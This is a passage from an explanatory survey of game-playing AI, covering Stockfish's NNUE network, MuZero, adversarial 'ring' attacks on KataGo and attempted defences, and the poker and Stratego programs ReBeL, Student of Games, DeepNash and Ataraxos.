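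DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers built their own version. Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, started the project in 2018 by adapting Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. Volunteers' computers generated the training games for the new program, Leela Chess Zero. It beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in a 2019 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition between engines, and 52.5–47.5 in a 2020 final. The two programs were then nearly equal in strength but worked very differently. Leela evaluated positions with a large network running on graphics cards, while Stockfish used a simple formula and examined hundreds of times more positions.

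### A small network for alpha-beta search

Programmers had tried to combine neural networks with alpha-beta search before. Giraffe (2015) and DeepChess (2016) learned to evaluate chess positions, but their networks were so slow that engines with hand-written formulas searched much deeper and beat them. Learned evaluations also made occasional large errors, which alpha-beta search, unlike MCTS, does not average out.

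The solution came from shogi. By 2018, several shogi programs were using a search based on Stockfish's. For one of them, the programmer Yu Nasu designed a small network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the letters reversed. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, Hisayori Noda, who goes by Nodchip, built the network into Stockfish 10 in 2019, partly to give back to the chess programmers. The shogi programmer Motohiro Isozaki had predicted that it would make Stockfish about 100 points stronger.

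The network is fast because a move changes very little of its input. In the 2020 version, each input stands for a fact such as "my king is on g1 and there is a white knight on f3". There are about 41,000 such facts for each side, but at most 30 are true at once, one for each piece other than the kings. The first layer stores a list of 256 numbers for each fact and outputs the sum of the lists for the facts that are true.

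When White moves a knight from f3 to e5, the program subtracts the 256 numbers for "knight on f3" from the old sum and adds the 256 numbers for "knight on e5". This takes two operations per number instead of thirty. A capture takes three, because the program also subtracts the captured piece's numbers. Only a king move requires adding up a side's sum from scratch, because every fact for that side includes its king's square. When the search takes back a move, the program restores the saved sum.

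The first layer contains about 10.5 million weights and the later layers only about 17,000, so the program can recalculate the later layers for every position, whereas AlphaZero's network recalculated everything. The program runs on an ordinary processor. The design also suits alpha-beta search, which moves through the tree one move at a time, so almost every new position differs from the last by a single move.

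Stockfish's developers added the network on 6 August 2020. They had trained it on millions of positions to predict the score from a moderately deep search, so it learned from search much as AlphaGo Zero had. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests against the same program with the old formula. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 93 points. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads, it gained 89 points, so Isozaki's prediction was almost right.

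Stockfish kept its hand-written formula alongside the network for several years. Its developers removed the formula in version 16.1, in 2024, and still reported a gain of up to 27 points over version 16. The leading engine thus lost the evaluation terms that people like Joel Benjamin had worked out for Deep Blue, but people still choose the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs for which pieces threaten which others, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns.

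### Stockfish and Leela today

Stockfish also learns from Leela Chess Zero. For version 19, released in the second half of 2026, the Stockfish team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. A network that large would be too slow to use in Stockfish's search, but it can score training positions in advance, and Stockfish's small network learns to imitate those scores. The leading chess engine therefore combines alpha-beta search, which dates back to the 1950s, with a shogi programmer's network design and training scores from a program descended from AlphaZero. All three are borrowed components in the sense used in the first section.

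Stockfish has been stronger than its competitors for most of the time since 2020. According to the Stockfish team, in 2023 it won the TCEC's season 24 final and several events of the other main competition, the Computer Chess Championship, with Leela as the challenger in most of the finals. Leela won that year's TCEC Cup 11 with a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. In the release notes for version 19, the Stockfish team describes its engine as consistently at the top of engine championships.

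Stockfish's developers measure progress by playing each release against the previous one, and the gains have been fairly steady. Version 18 was up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17, and version 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, which means an average score of about 56%. Engines at this level draw nearly every game that starts from a balanced position, so testers use openings that favour one side and have the engines play each one twice, switching colours. Version 19 wins more than three times as many of these pairs as it loses. According to the Stockfish team, version 18 examines more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest computers, about four times as many as Deep Blue did with its custom chips.

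In chess, general methods have only partly replaced specialized ones. Learned evaluation completely replaced hand-written evaluation in both lineages. But MCTS, the more general search method, did not replace alpha-beta search, and the best engine is still one that can play only chess and closely related variants.

### MuZero: learning without the rules

DeepMind went in the opposite direction from Stockfish, making its method less specific to each game. AlphaZero needed the rules of a game to search, so its method could not be used for tasks whose rules nobody can write down. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses that model to search.

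MuZero's network has three parts. The representation function turns what the program observes, such as a Go board or a video game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, the same kinds of output as AlphaZero's network.

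When MuZero considers a move in Go and the opponent's reply, it converts the current board into a hidden state once. It then applies the dynamics function for its own move and again for the reply, and uses the prediction function to estimate the value of the result. The search uses hidden states instead of board positions, but MCTS otherwise works much as it does in AlphaZero.

Training starts from a position in a game that MuZero has already played. The program converts it into a hidden state and applies the dynamics function to the next five moves that were in fact played. At each step *k*, it compares three predictions with what it now knows, and the procedure adjusts all three parts of the network together to reduce

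Σₖ [ error in reward + error in value + error in move probabilities ]

plus a small term that discourages large weights. The target for the move probabilities is the share of visits each move received in the search, as in AlphaGo Zero. The target for the value in board games is the final result. Video games can go on for a long time and give points along the way, so there the target is

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

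where the *u*s are the rewards MuZero received over the next *n* steps, ν is the search's estimate of what would follow, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With *n* = 3, γ = 0.9, rewards of 0, 10 and 0, and an estimate of 50, the target is 9 + 0.729 × 50, or about 45.

The hidden state only has to contain what the network needs for its three predictions, so it need not resemble the board. This was the main difference from earlier programs that learned models of video games. Many of those tried to predict every pixel on the screen, though most pixels have no bearing on what to do next.

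MuZero did not play entirely without the rules, because it was given the legal moves in the current position. It was not given them for later positions in its search, but it learned not to consider illegal moves there because they never occurred in its games.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari video games, a standard test on which programs that plan ahead had done badly. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which did not plan ahead. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games, but it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player gets no points until completing a long series of correct actions.

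Planning also helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari games. In Go, it trained with about a tenth of a second per move but kept improving when given up to ten seconds, and it played as well as AlphaZero, which used the real rules. In the Atari games, it hardly improved beyond about 100 simulations and played well even without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the learned model may be less accurate there.

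MuZero extended one learning method from board games to video games, and DeepMind later trained it to decide how many bits to use for each frame of a compressed video. It still had to learn every task separately. The 2019 version also assumed that an action has only one possible outcome, which rules out dice, and according to a footnote in its paper, it did not directly address games like poker. A 2022 version learned backgammon, which uses dice, but hidden cards were a harder problem and required ideas from the poker programs.

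### Programs that beat KataGo by playing badly

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program. It learns from self-play as AlphaZero did, but Wu added some knowledge of Go, such as an input that marks stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. He also had the network predict who would own each point at the end of the game, which gives it more to learn from each game. With these additions, training took far less computation. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, after only 513 days of training on a single graphics card. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. By 2022, KataGo had trained for the equivalent of 15,000 such days.

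Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their method was similar to AlphaZero's, with two changes. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, learning only from its own moves, and it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. Because the attacker began with random play, they first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

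The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the strict scoring rules of computer Go. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played with very little or no search. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and trained a second attacker.

This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Human amateurs beat the attacker easily. Training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

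The weakness concerns stones that form a ring. In Go, a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, and a group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces that the opponent cannot fill. The attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it, then surrounds the resulting ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe when it is not. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole ring. A human player would see the problem and save the group in time.

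Wu thought that the network judges a group by passing information between neighbouring stones, a method that works for ordinary groups but not for all large ones. Information that travels round a ring returns to where it started, so the network could easily count the same escape routes twice. Wang and colleagues compared two almost identical positions, one with a closed ring and one with a gap in it, and found that the difference showed up strongly in a few parts of one layer.

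The attacker also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never played before. People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned it from the game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo program on a public server, and he won even after giving it nine extra stones. A professional with that advantage would practically never lose to a person or a computer.

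### Three attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, began from positions where the trick was under way. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new KataGo, it won 47% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly, to find out whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. They trained the transformer from scratch, and it won two of three games against professionals. They then trained new attackers against each of the three defences.

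| Program under attack | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | more of the same | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | repeated attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
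| Transformer program | different network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from the team's own summary, *Beyond the Board*. All the attackers in the table still used rings, which varied in size and in the shapes inside them. A person can defend against all of them in the same way, but KataGo learned to deal with each variant it had seen and then failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, which makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

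The defences did make attacks take more computing. One attacker against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training did not improve its results. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might one day make a Go program safe.

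Since a transformer had the same weakness, the researchers suspected the training method. Tesauro had worried that self-play without dice would cover too few kinds of position. Neither side attacks rings in KataGo's ordinary training games, so training does not teach the network that rings are dangerous. In theory, an ideal form of self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, but actual self-play can stop far short of one without anyone noticing. Professionals and amateurs had studied with KataGo for about three years before a program found the flaw. Poker researchers look for this kind of weakness when they measure exploitability.

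In the summer of 2026, Wu and his collaborators released transformer networks for KataGo. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes them in *Transformers are here* as significantly stronger at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Their greater strength is little reassurance that they can withstand attacks using rings. The 2022 version was vulnerable despite being far stronger than any human, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost to the same kind of attack.

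KataGo is still superhuman by the standard in the first section, because it beats the best players by a wide margin when they play normal Go. But a player far below their level can beat it by using one trick. A rating doesn't reveal this weakness because it averages results against ordinary opponents.

### Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match. He lost the first game badly, won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July and won the third by 11.5 points two days later. According to the South Korean newspaper report *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), the second game made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

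KataGo gave Shin a handicap of two stones in every game. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, puts the handicap's value at about 17 points. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, gives Shin a lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning before the third game began. The 99% is presumably the chance if both sides play equally well from then on. KataGo won back all of the lead in the first game, about three quarters of it in the second and a bit more than a third in the third.

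The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, and 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. In the second game, which lasted about 290 moves, KataGo had at most 50 minutes in total, while Shin used around four hours.

Shin planned to protect his lead. In the second game he chose a long, complicated opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He avoided fights where he could. He said afterwards that he had thought he was losing in the middle of the game. In the third game he built a large territory in the centre and kept counting the score until the end. The reports describe him playing ordinary Go rather than using the ring trick.

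The result is still impressive. Before the match, most people in the Go world thought one win would be a success for Shin, and the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo pointed out that KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly with the same handicap. But the match was only three games long, and Shin would have won it half the time if two stones and the extra time had made the sides exactly equal.

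The PC Gamer headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* does not mention the handicap. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie had no handicap when they lost to AlphaGo. The 2026 games suggest that the best human player needs a head start of about 18 points and several times as much thinking time to have an even chance against KataGo.

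## Hidden information from 2020 to 2026: joining game theory, learning and search

AlphaZero's network learned from its own search, game after game. Until 2020, no program had learned a large game with hidden cards that way. Libratus and Pluribus started from a precomputed strategy and searched only during play, while DeepStack's networks learned from randomly generated situations. Poker researchers first needed a way to describe a hand so that, like a chess position, it had a definite value a network could learn.

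### Turning hidden cards into public probabilities

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain the solution with a simple card game. Two players each get one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On her turn, a player announces how likely she is to take each action with each card she might hold. The referee then picks her action at random, using the probabilities she gave for the card she actually holds.

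Ann can announce exactly the strategy she would have followed if she could see her card, so the two versions are strategically the same game. But the second version has no private information. Both players hear every announcement and see every action, so both can calculate the probability of each card. Suppose Ann's card is equally likely to be a jack, a queen or a king, and she announces that she always bets with the king, never with the queen and a third of the time with the jack. If the referee then checks for her, she cannot have the king. She would have checked every time with the queen and two times in three with the jack, so she now has the queen with 60% probability and the jack with 40%.

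In the 52-card game, the public belief state contains 104 such probabilities, one per card for each player. A "move" in the referee's version consists of 156 numbers, three for each card. DeepStack's networks already took the public belief state as input, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains why a value network needs it. A network that receives only the betting has to score a situation that has no definite value, and one that receives the player's own card scores a situation that the opponent cannot see.

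### ReBeL: poker learned by self-play

ReBeL, the program that Brown and colleagues built at Facebook, combines public belief states with self-play. It starts from the public belief state at the beginning of a hand and builds the tree of the next few actions. It then runs CFR on this small tree, using a network to estimate what each possible hand is worth at the tree's edge. Whenever CFR changes the strategies, the probabilities at the edge change too, so ReBeL runs the network again in each round. When CFR finishes, the average value of each hand at the start of the tree becomes a training example. ReBeL then moves to one of the states at the edge and repeats the process until the hand is over. As in TD-Gammon, the real results at the end of the game gradually shape the estimates for earlier states.

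In chess or Go, the probabilities in a public belief state are all 0 or 1, and ReBeL is similar to AlphaZero but uses a different kind of search.

Brown and colleagues compare DeepStack's training to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones, since most random situations never come up in play. DeepStack's designers used poker knowledge to make up for this. In a shortened form of hold'em, a network trained on random probabilities learned nothing useful. ReBeL, which trained through self-play, became about as hard to exploit as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. The best poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations.

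A real opponent doesn't announce their strategy, so the program has to guess it, and the opponent can exploit that guess. In the doubled-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors, CFR might estimate that Ann plays rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%. Against that mix, always playing paper is as good a reply as any, but if Ann knows that Bob's program will do this, she can play scissors and win $2 every game. Libratus and DeepStack dealt with this by adding constraints to the search. ReBeL just stops CFR at a randomly chosen round and assumes that both players follow the strategies from that round. In some rounds Ann leans towards rock and in others towards scissors, so Bob's replies vary too. Brown and colleagues prove that, on average, his replies approach an equilibrium.

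ReBeL beat Dong Kim, who had done best of Libratus's four opponents, by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. A player who was only Kim's equal would do that well about once in 120 tries. This is much less evidence than Libratus had, and against Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 computer champion, ReBeL won only 9 mbb per hand, while Libratus had won 63. ReBeL's main achievement was reaching this level with far less poker knowledge, though people still chose the bet sizes it considered, at most nine at a time. Facebook did not release the poker code, which would have been useful to cheats. ReBeL could work out a strategy for any stacks or bet sizes within seconds, while earlier programs generally assumed particular ones.

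### Student of Games: one algorithm for both kinds of game

ReBeL had shown its strength only in poker and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) applied one algorithm to chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard. Several of the researchers, including Michael Bowling, had built DeepStack. The paper appeared in a journal in 2023.

The algorithm has to search very differently in different games. A chess program needs to look many moves ahead along a few promising lines. A poker program can look a short way ahead, but it has to go over the same few actions many times until the probabilities balance. Schmid and colleagues combined the two in an algorithm they call growing-tree CFR, which alternates between two phases:

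1. **Update.** The program runs CFR on the tree it has built so far. A network supplies the values at the edge, as in ReBeL.
2. **Expand.** The program draws a hidden holding at random from the current probabilities and follows the tree downwards until it reaches a new position, which it adds. Half the time it picks moves with AlphaGo's selection rule, and half the time it follows the average strategy from CFR.

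In chess and Go, the program adds only the most promising new move each time it expands its search tree, because one good move is enough. In games with hidden information it adds every move, because a good strategy may need to mix several of them. In tests on chess, the program made up to 60,000 expansions per move and ran one update after every ten. In poker it made ten expansions and ran 100 updates after each.

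Student of Games also had to generalise DeepStack's way of staying consistent from one decision to the next. In poker every bet is public, so the last search tree always contains the current situation, and the program can reuse the values it needs. In Scotland Yard the fugitive, Mr. X, moves unseen, and the old tree may not contain the new situation. Student of Games therefore goes back to the closest situation in the old tree and searches forward from there.

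The network learns from the results of self-play games, as in AlphaZero, and from positions that come up during search. The search uses the network to evaluate positions at the edge of the tree. The program saves some of these positions, solves each one with a fresh search, and trains the network on the answers. The fresh searches reach new positions that the network must evaluate, and the program saves a tenth or a fifth of those as well. The network therefore also learns about positions that never came up in a game but that the search needs to evaluate.

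### What the proof covers

Schmid and colleagues prove that after *D* rounds of re-solving in a game, the exploitability of the program's strategy is at most

(5D + 2) · (F·ε + N·U·√(A/T))

Here ε is the network's largest error, *F* is the largest number of situations at the edge of the tree, and *N* is the largest number of decision points inside it. *U* is the largest difference in value between any two strategies, *A* is the largest number of actions at a decision point, and *T* is the number of rounds.

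The second term in the brackets shrinks with more rounds at the same rate as the bound for ordinary CFR, even though the tree grows during the search. A decision point added late has had fewer rounds to build up regret, and the network's error already covers the rounds before it was added. The first term does not shrink however long the program searches, so the network's accuracy limits how tight the guarantee can be. The factor in front grows linearly with the length of the game. It is 52 after ten re-solving steps, which makes the guarantee rather loose.

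The proof also requires the program to add every action when it expands the tree. For chess and Go, where it adds one at a time, Schmid and colleagues claim only that play becomes perfect in the limit. In poker, the program chose among four or five actions out of as many as 20,000, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the full game, a problem DeepStack also had. Tests on two small games, Leduc hold'em and Scotland Yard on a tiny map, support the theory, with exploitability falling both with more training and with more search.

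### The price of generality

Schmid and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaZero with a similar amount of computing power and held a tournament in each board game. The weakest program in each tournament has a rating of zero.

| Chess program | Elo | Go program | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 60,000 simulations | 592 | AlphaZero, 16,000 simulations | 3,139 |
| Stockfish 8, 16 threads, 4 seconds | 530 | AlphaZero, 8,000 simulations | 2,875 |
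| AlphaZero, 8,000 simulations | 455 | Student of Games, 16,000 simulations | 1,970 |
| Student of Games, 60,000 simulations | 420 | Student of Games, 8,000 simulations | 1,902 |
| Stockfish 8, 4 threads, 1 second | 382 | Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 869 |
| Student of Games, 8,000 simulations | 268 | Pachi, 10,000 simulations | 231 |
| Stockfish 8, 1 thread, 0.1 seconds | 0 | GNU Go | 0 |

In chess, Student of Games was 172 Elo points behind AlphaZero when both used 60,000 simulations, which gives it an expected score of about 27%. In Go it was nearly 1,200 points behind, and it won two of 400 games against a version of AlphaZero that used half as many simulations. Schmid and colleagues estimated that it played Go at the level of a top amateur, perhaps a professional. AlphaGo had passed that level by 2016.

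The Student of Games (SoG) paper calls the gap "the price of SoG's generality" and suggests that MCTS is more efficient than CFR when nothing is hidden. MCTS follows one line through the tree per simulation, whereas every CFR update visits the whole tree. The ratings fit this explanation in Go, where doubling the number of simulations gained AlphaZero 264 points and Student of Games only 68, but not in chess, where both gained about 140 to 150 points from 7.5 times as many simulations.

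Specialised poker programs also outperformed Student of Games. It beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available program for two-player no-limit hold'em, by 7 ± 3 mbb per hand. Against the same opponent, Brown and colleagues reported a win rate of 45 mbb per hand for ReBeL, and the developers of Supremus, a refined version of DeepStack, reported 176. An attacking program that could only call or fold lost 434 mbb per hand to Student of Games, about as much as it lost to DeepStack.

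Student of Games did best in Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase Mr. X through London for 24 rounds. The detectives always see whether he takes a taxi, a bus or the underground, but they see his location only in certain rounds. The strongest earlier program, PimBot, used MCTS with hand-written rules for the game. Student of Games won 55% of 2,000 games against it, using 400 simulations per move while PimBot used 10 million. Few researchers had worked on Scotland Yard, so this is a weaker test than the other three. Schmid and colleagues tested their program only against other programs, not against people.

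Student of Games, like AlphaZero, is retrained for each game. It supports the single-line view to the extent that one algorithm plays four very different games well. But in chess, Go and poker, the strongest programs in 2021 were specialised ones.

### When the list of hidden holdings is too long

ReBeL and Student of Games both need a probability for every hand or hidden position a player might have. In hold'em that means 1,326 possible pairs of cards, which is easy to handle. In Scotland Yard it means the places where Mr. X could be.

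In the board game Stratego, the list is too long for any computer to store. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board, and each of the more than 10³³ possible arrangements would need its own probability. The players take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal the two pieces, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. Capturing the enemy flag wins the game. The proofs for ReBeL and Student of Games hold for Stratego in principle, but nobody can run the algorithms on it.

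One alternative is to train a network that takes as input only what its player can see and outputs move probabilities, as AlphaGo's policy network did. The network never needs a list of holdings, but plain self-play can cycle between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays too much rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and may never settle on playing each move one third of the time.

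DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) dealt with this in StarCraft II, a video game in which players act in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. It first learned from human games, then trained in a league that kept old versions of the program as opponents and included others trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. A program that has to beat all its predecessors can't keep cycling through the same strategies. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, classify this as a form of fictitious play, an old method in which a player keeps learning the best reply to the average of all earlier strategies. The method takes a lot of computation because every new reply requires a complete training run. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league for human players, but was not superhuman.

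### DeepNash: Stratego without search

DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) dealt with the circling differently. Its training added a penalty for departing from a fixed reference strategy, which made play settle at one point. That point then became the new reference and the process repeated, bringing DeepNash closer to an equilibrium each time. It chose its moves directly from the network, without looking ahead.

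The most detailed account of DeepNash's record comes from a rival team, which built the Stratego program Ataraxos. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon in April 2022, but notes that most strong players had left the site by then and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. The team had an interest in the comparison, but the championship results are hard to dismiss, and they show that DeepNash was strong but not superhuman.

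DeepNash was also expensive to train. It trained on 5.5 billion games, using 1,024 nodes of Google's specialised chips for two to three months, according to one of its designers. Sokota and colleagues estimate that this would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. They asked DeepMind for a match between DeepNash and their own program, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

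### How Ataraxos learns

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford developed Ataraxos. They released a preprint in November 2025, and Nature published the paper on 30 September 2026, according to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026). Gabriele Farina of MIT, the senior author, told Zewe that techniques from games like poker "definitely could not scale" to Stratego.

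Ataraxos has one network that arranges the pieces and another that moves them. Both learn by playing complete games against themselves, starting from random play. Like DeepNash, they pay a penalty for straying from a reference strategy. They also pay a second penalty for changing too much at once. In its simplest form, which goes by the name of magnetic mirror descent, the rule for updating a mix of moves is to choose the new mix that maximises

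expected winnings − α · (distance from the reference) − (1/η) · (distance from the old mix)

The "distance" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A larger α means a stronger pull towards the reference, and a larger η allows bigger steps.

Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors against itself with a mix of 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors. Against that mix, rock breaks even, paper wins $0.40 a round on average and scissors loses $0.40. If the reference is one third each and α and η are both 0.5, the rule gives a new mix of 54.3% rock, 26.5% paper and 19.2% scissors. After many updates, the mix settles at the equilibrium of one third each. Without the first penalty, the new mix would be 59.5% rock, 24.2% paper and 16.2% scissors, and later mixes would circle around the equilibrium and drift slowly away from it.

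The penalty can also pull the program away from the equilibrium. In the doubled-stakes version, the equilibrium has only 20% scissors, so a pull towards one third each makes the program play scissors too often. Ataraxos therefore starts with a strong pull and large steps, and reduces both during training. Sokota and colleagues, who compare the pull to a reserve of energy, found that reducing it too slowly kept the program from becoming as strong as it could have been. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then its play became too predictable and it had little capacity left to learn.

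Two further measures made training cheap. The team wrote a Stratego simulator that runs on graphics chips and updates millions of boards a second. They also trained the program only on moves that turned out much better or much worse than expected. This made each training step about 2.5 times as fast, and to the team's surprise, the program also needed fewer games to learn.

### How Ataraxos searches

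Ataraxos uses a third network, called a belief network, instead of a list of 10³³ probabilities. The team trained it on the finished program's own games. It receives the information a player can see and predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. The program can therefore draw plausible arrangements at random without listing them all.

When it is Ataraxos's turn, it goes through these steps:

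1. It draws a set of possible arrangements from the belief network.
2. For each move it is considering, it plays on from these arrangements for 40 plies, with the move network choosing for both sides, and the network then estimates the chances of winning.
3. It averages these estimates for each move.
4. It applies the update rule once more, using the averages as the expected winnings, and draws its move at random from the new mix.

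The search does the same thing as one more step of training, but only for the current position. It can take a bigger step than in training because the estimates are more accurate and a mistake can't spoil the network's play in other positions. A search of 1,000 playouts takes about 1.3 seconds on one graphics chip.

Sokota and colleagues measured how much each part contributes.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
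|---|---|
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent plays at random | 2,148 |
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the move network's strategy | 1,733 |

The last version did much worse than no search at all, because it exploited quirks in the move network's play that other opponents don't share. Search gained only about 120 rating points in Stratego, compared with more than 2,100 for AlphaGo Zero in Go. The gain was smaller partly because good Stratego players have to act at random, so weaker players win more often and the ratings bunch together. Sokota and colleagues also acknowledge that a search that imitates a single training step can only help so much, however long it runs.

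### The matches in Stratego

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost one and drew four. An equally strong player would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games in about one of every 3,900 such matches. All 20 games are on the team's website, in AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.

The conditions favoured Niemeijer more than most earlier matches in other games had favoured the human side. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could spend three weeks looking for a weakness and then exploit it repeatedly. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, on top of a $1,000 fee. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against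 attendees at the 2025 world championship.

This is good evidence that Ataraxos is superhuman at Stratego, but not that it has no weaknesses. Nobody can calculate its exploitability, and playing 20 games is a much less thorough search for flaws than training a program to attack it, which is how researchers found that KataGo misjudges rings of stones.

Training took 16 graphics chips for a week and four more for four days. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at less than $8,000 in 2025, roughly a five-hundredth of what they estimate for DeepNash. The program also played about a thirtieth as many training games as DeepNash. As with Pluribus, a better method achieved more with far less computing power.

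Barrage Stratego is a faster variant with eight pieces per side. The team tested Ataraxos at this variant against three of the four top-ranked players, in series of 50 games.

| Opponent (world ranking) | Version | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4th) | network only | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot (3rd) | network only | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1st) | network only | 26 | 21 | 3 |
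| Pim Niemeijer (1st) | with search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Luck could easily explain the close result of the first series against Niemeijer, but it is very unlikely to explain all four series together. By the last series, he had also played 50 games against a program that arranged its pieces in the same way.

### Hanabi and dou dizhu

Sokota and colleagues retrained the method on two card games with quite different structures. In Hanabi, two to five players work together to play cards in the right order. They see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only limited hints. Teams made up entirely of copies of Ataraxos using search reached the maximum score of 25 in 78% of games with two players, 90% with three, 88% with four and 58% with five. These are the best results for every number of players. For two players, training took about a hundredth of the computing power used for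 the previous record.

Dou dizhu is one of China's most popular card games. One player, the landlord, plays against two peasants, who cooperate without seeing each other's cards. The first player to run out of cards wins for their side. Ataraxos beat PerfectDou, the best earlier program, by an average of 0.20 points a game, and by 0.15 without search. The paper reports no matches against people in either card game, so it doesn't show that Ataraxos is superhuman at them.

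The two-player theory behind the poker programs does not cover Hanabi, which has no opponent, or dou dizhu, which has partners on one side, yet the same approach worked in both. Ataraxos was also retrained for each game, with settings the team chose separately. Like nearly all earlier programs, it needs a fast, accurate simulator of the game.

### Do plain learning methods match CFR?

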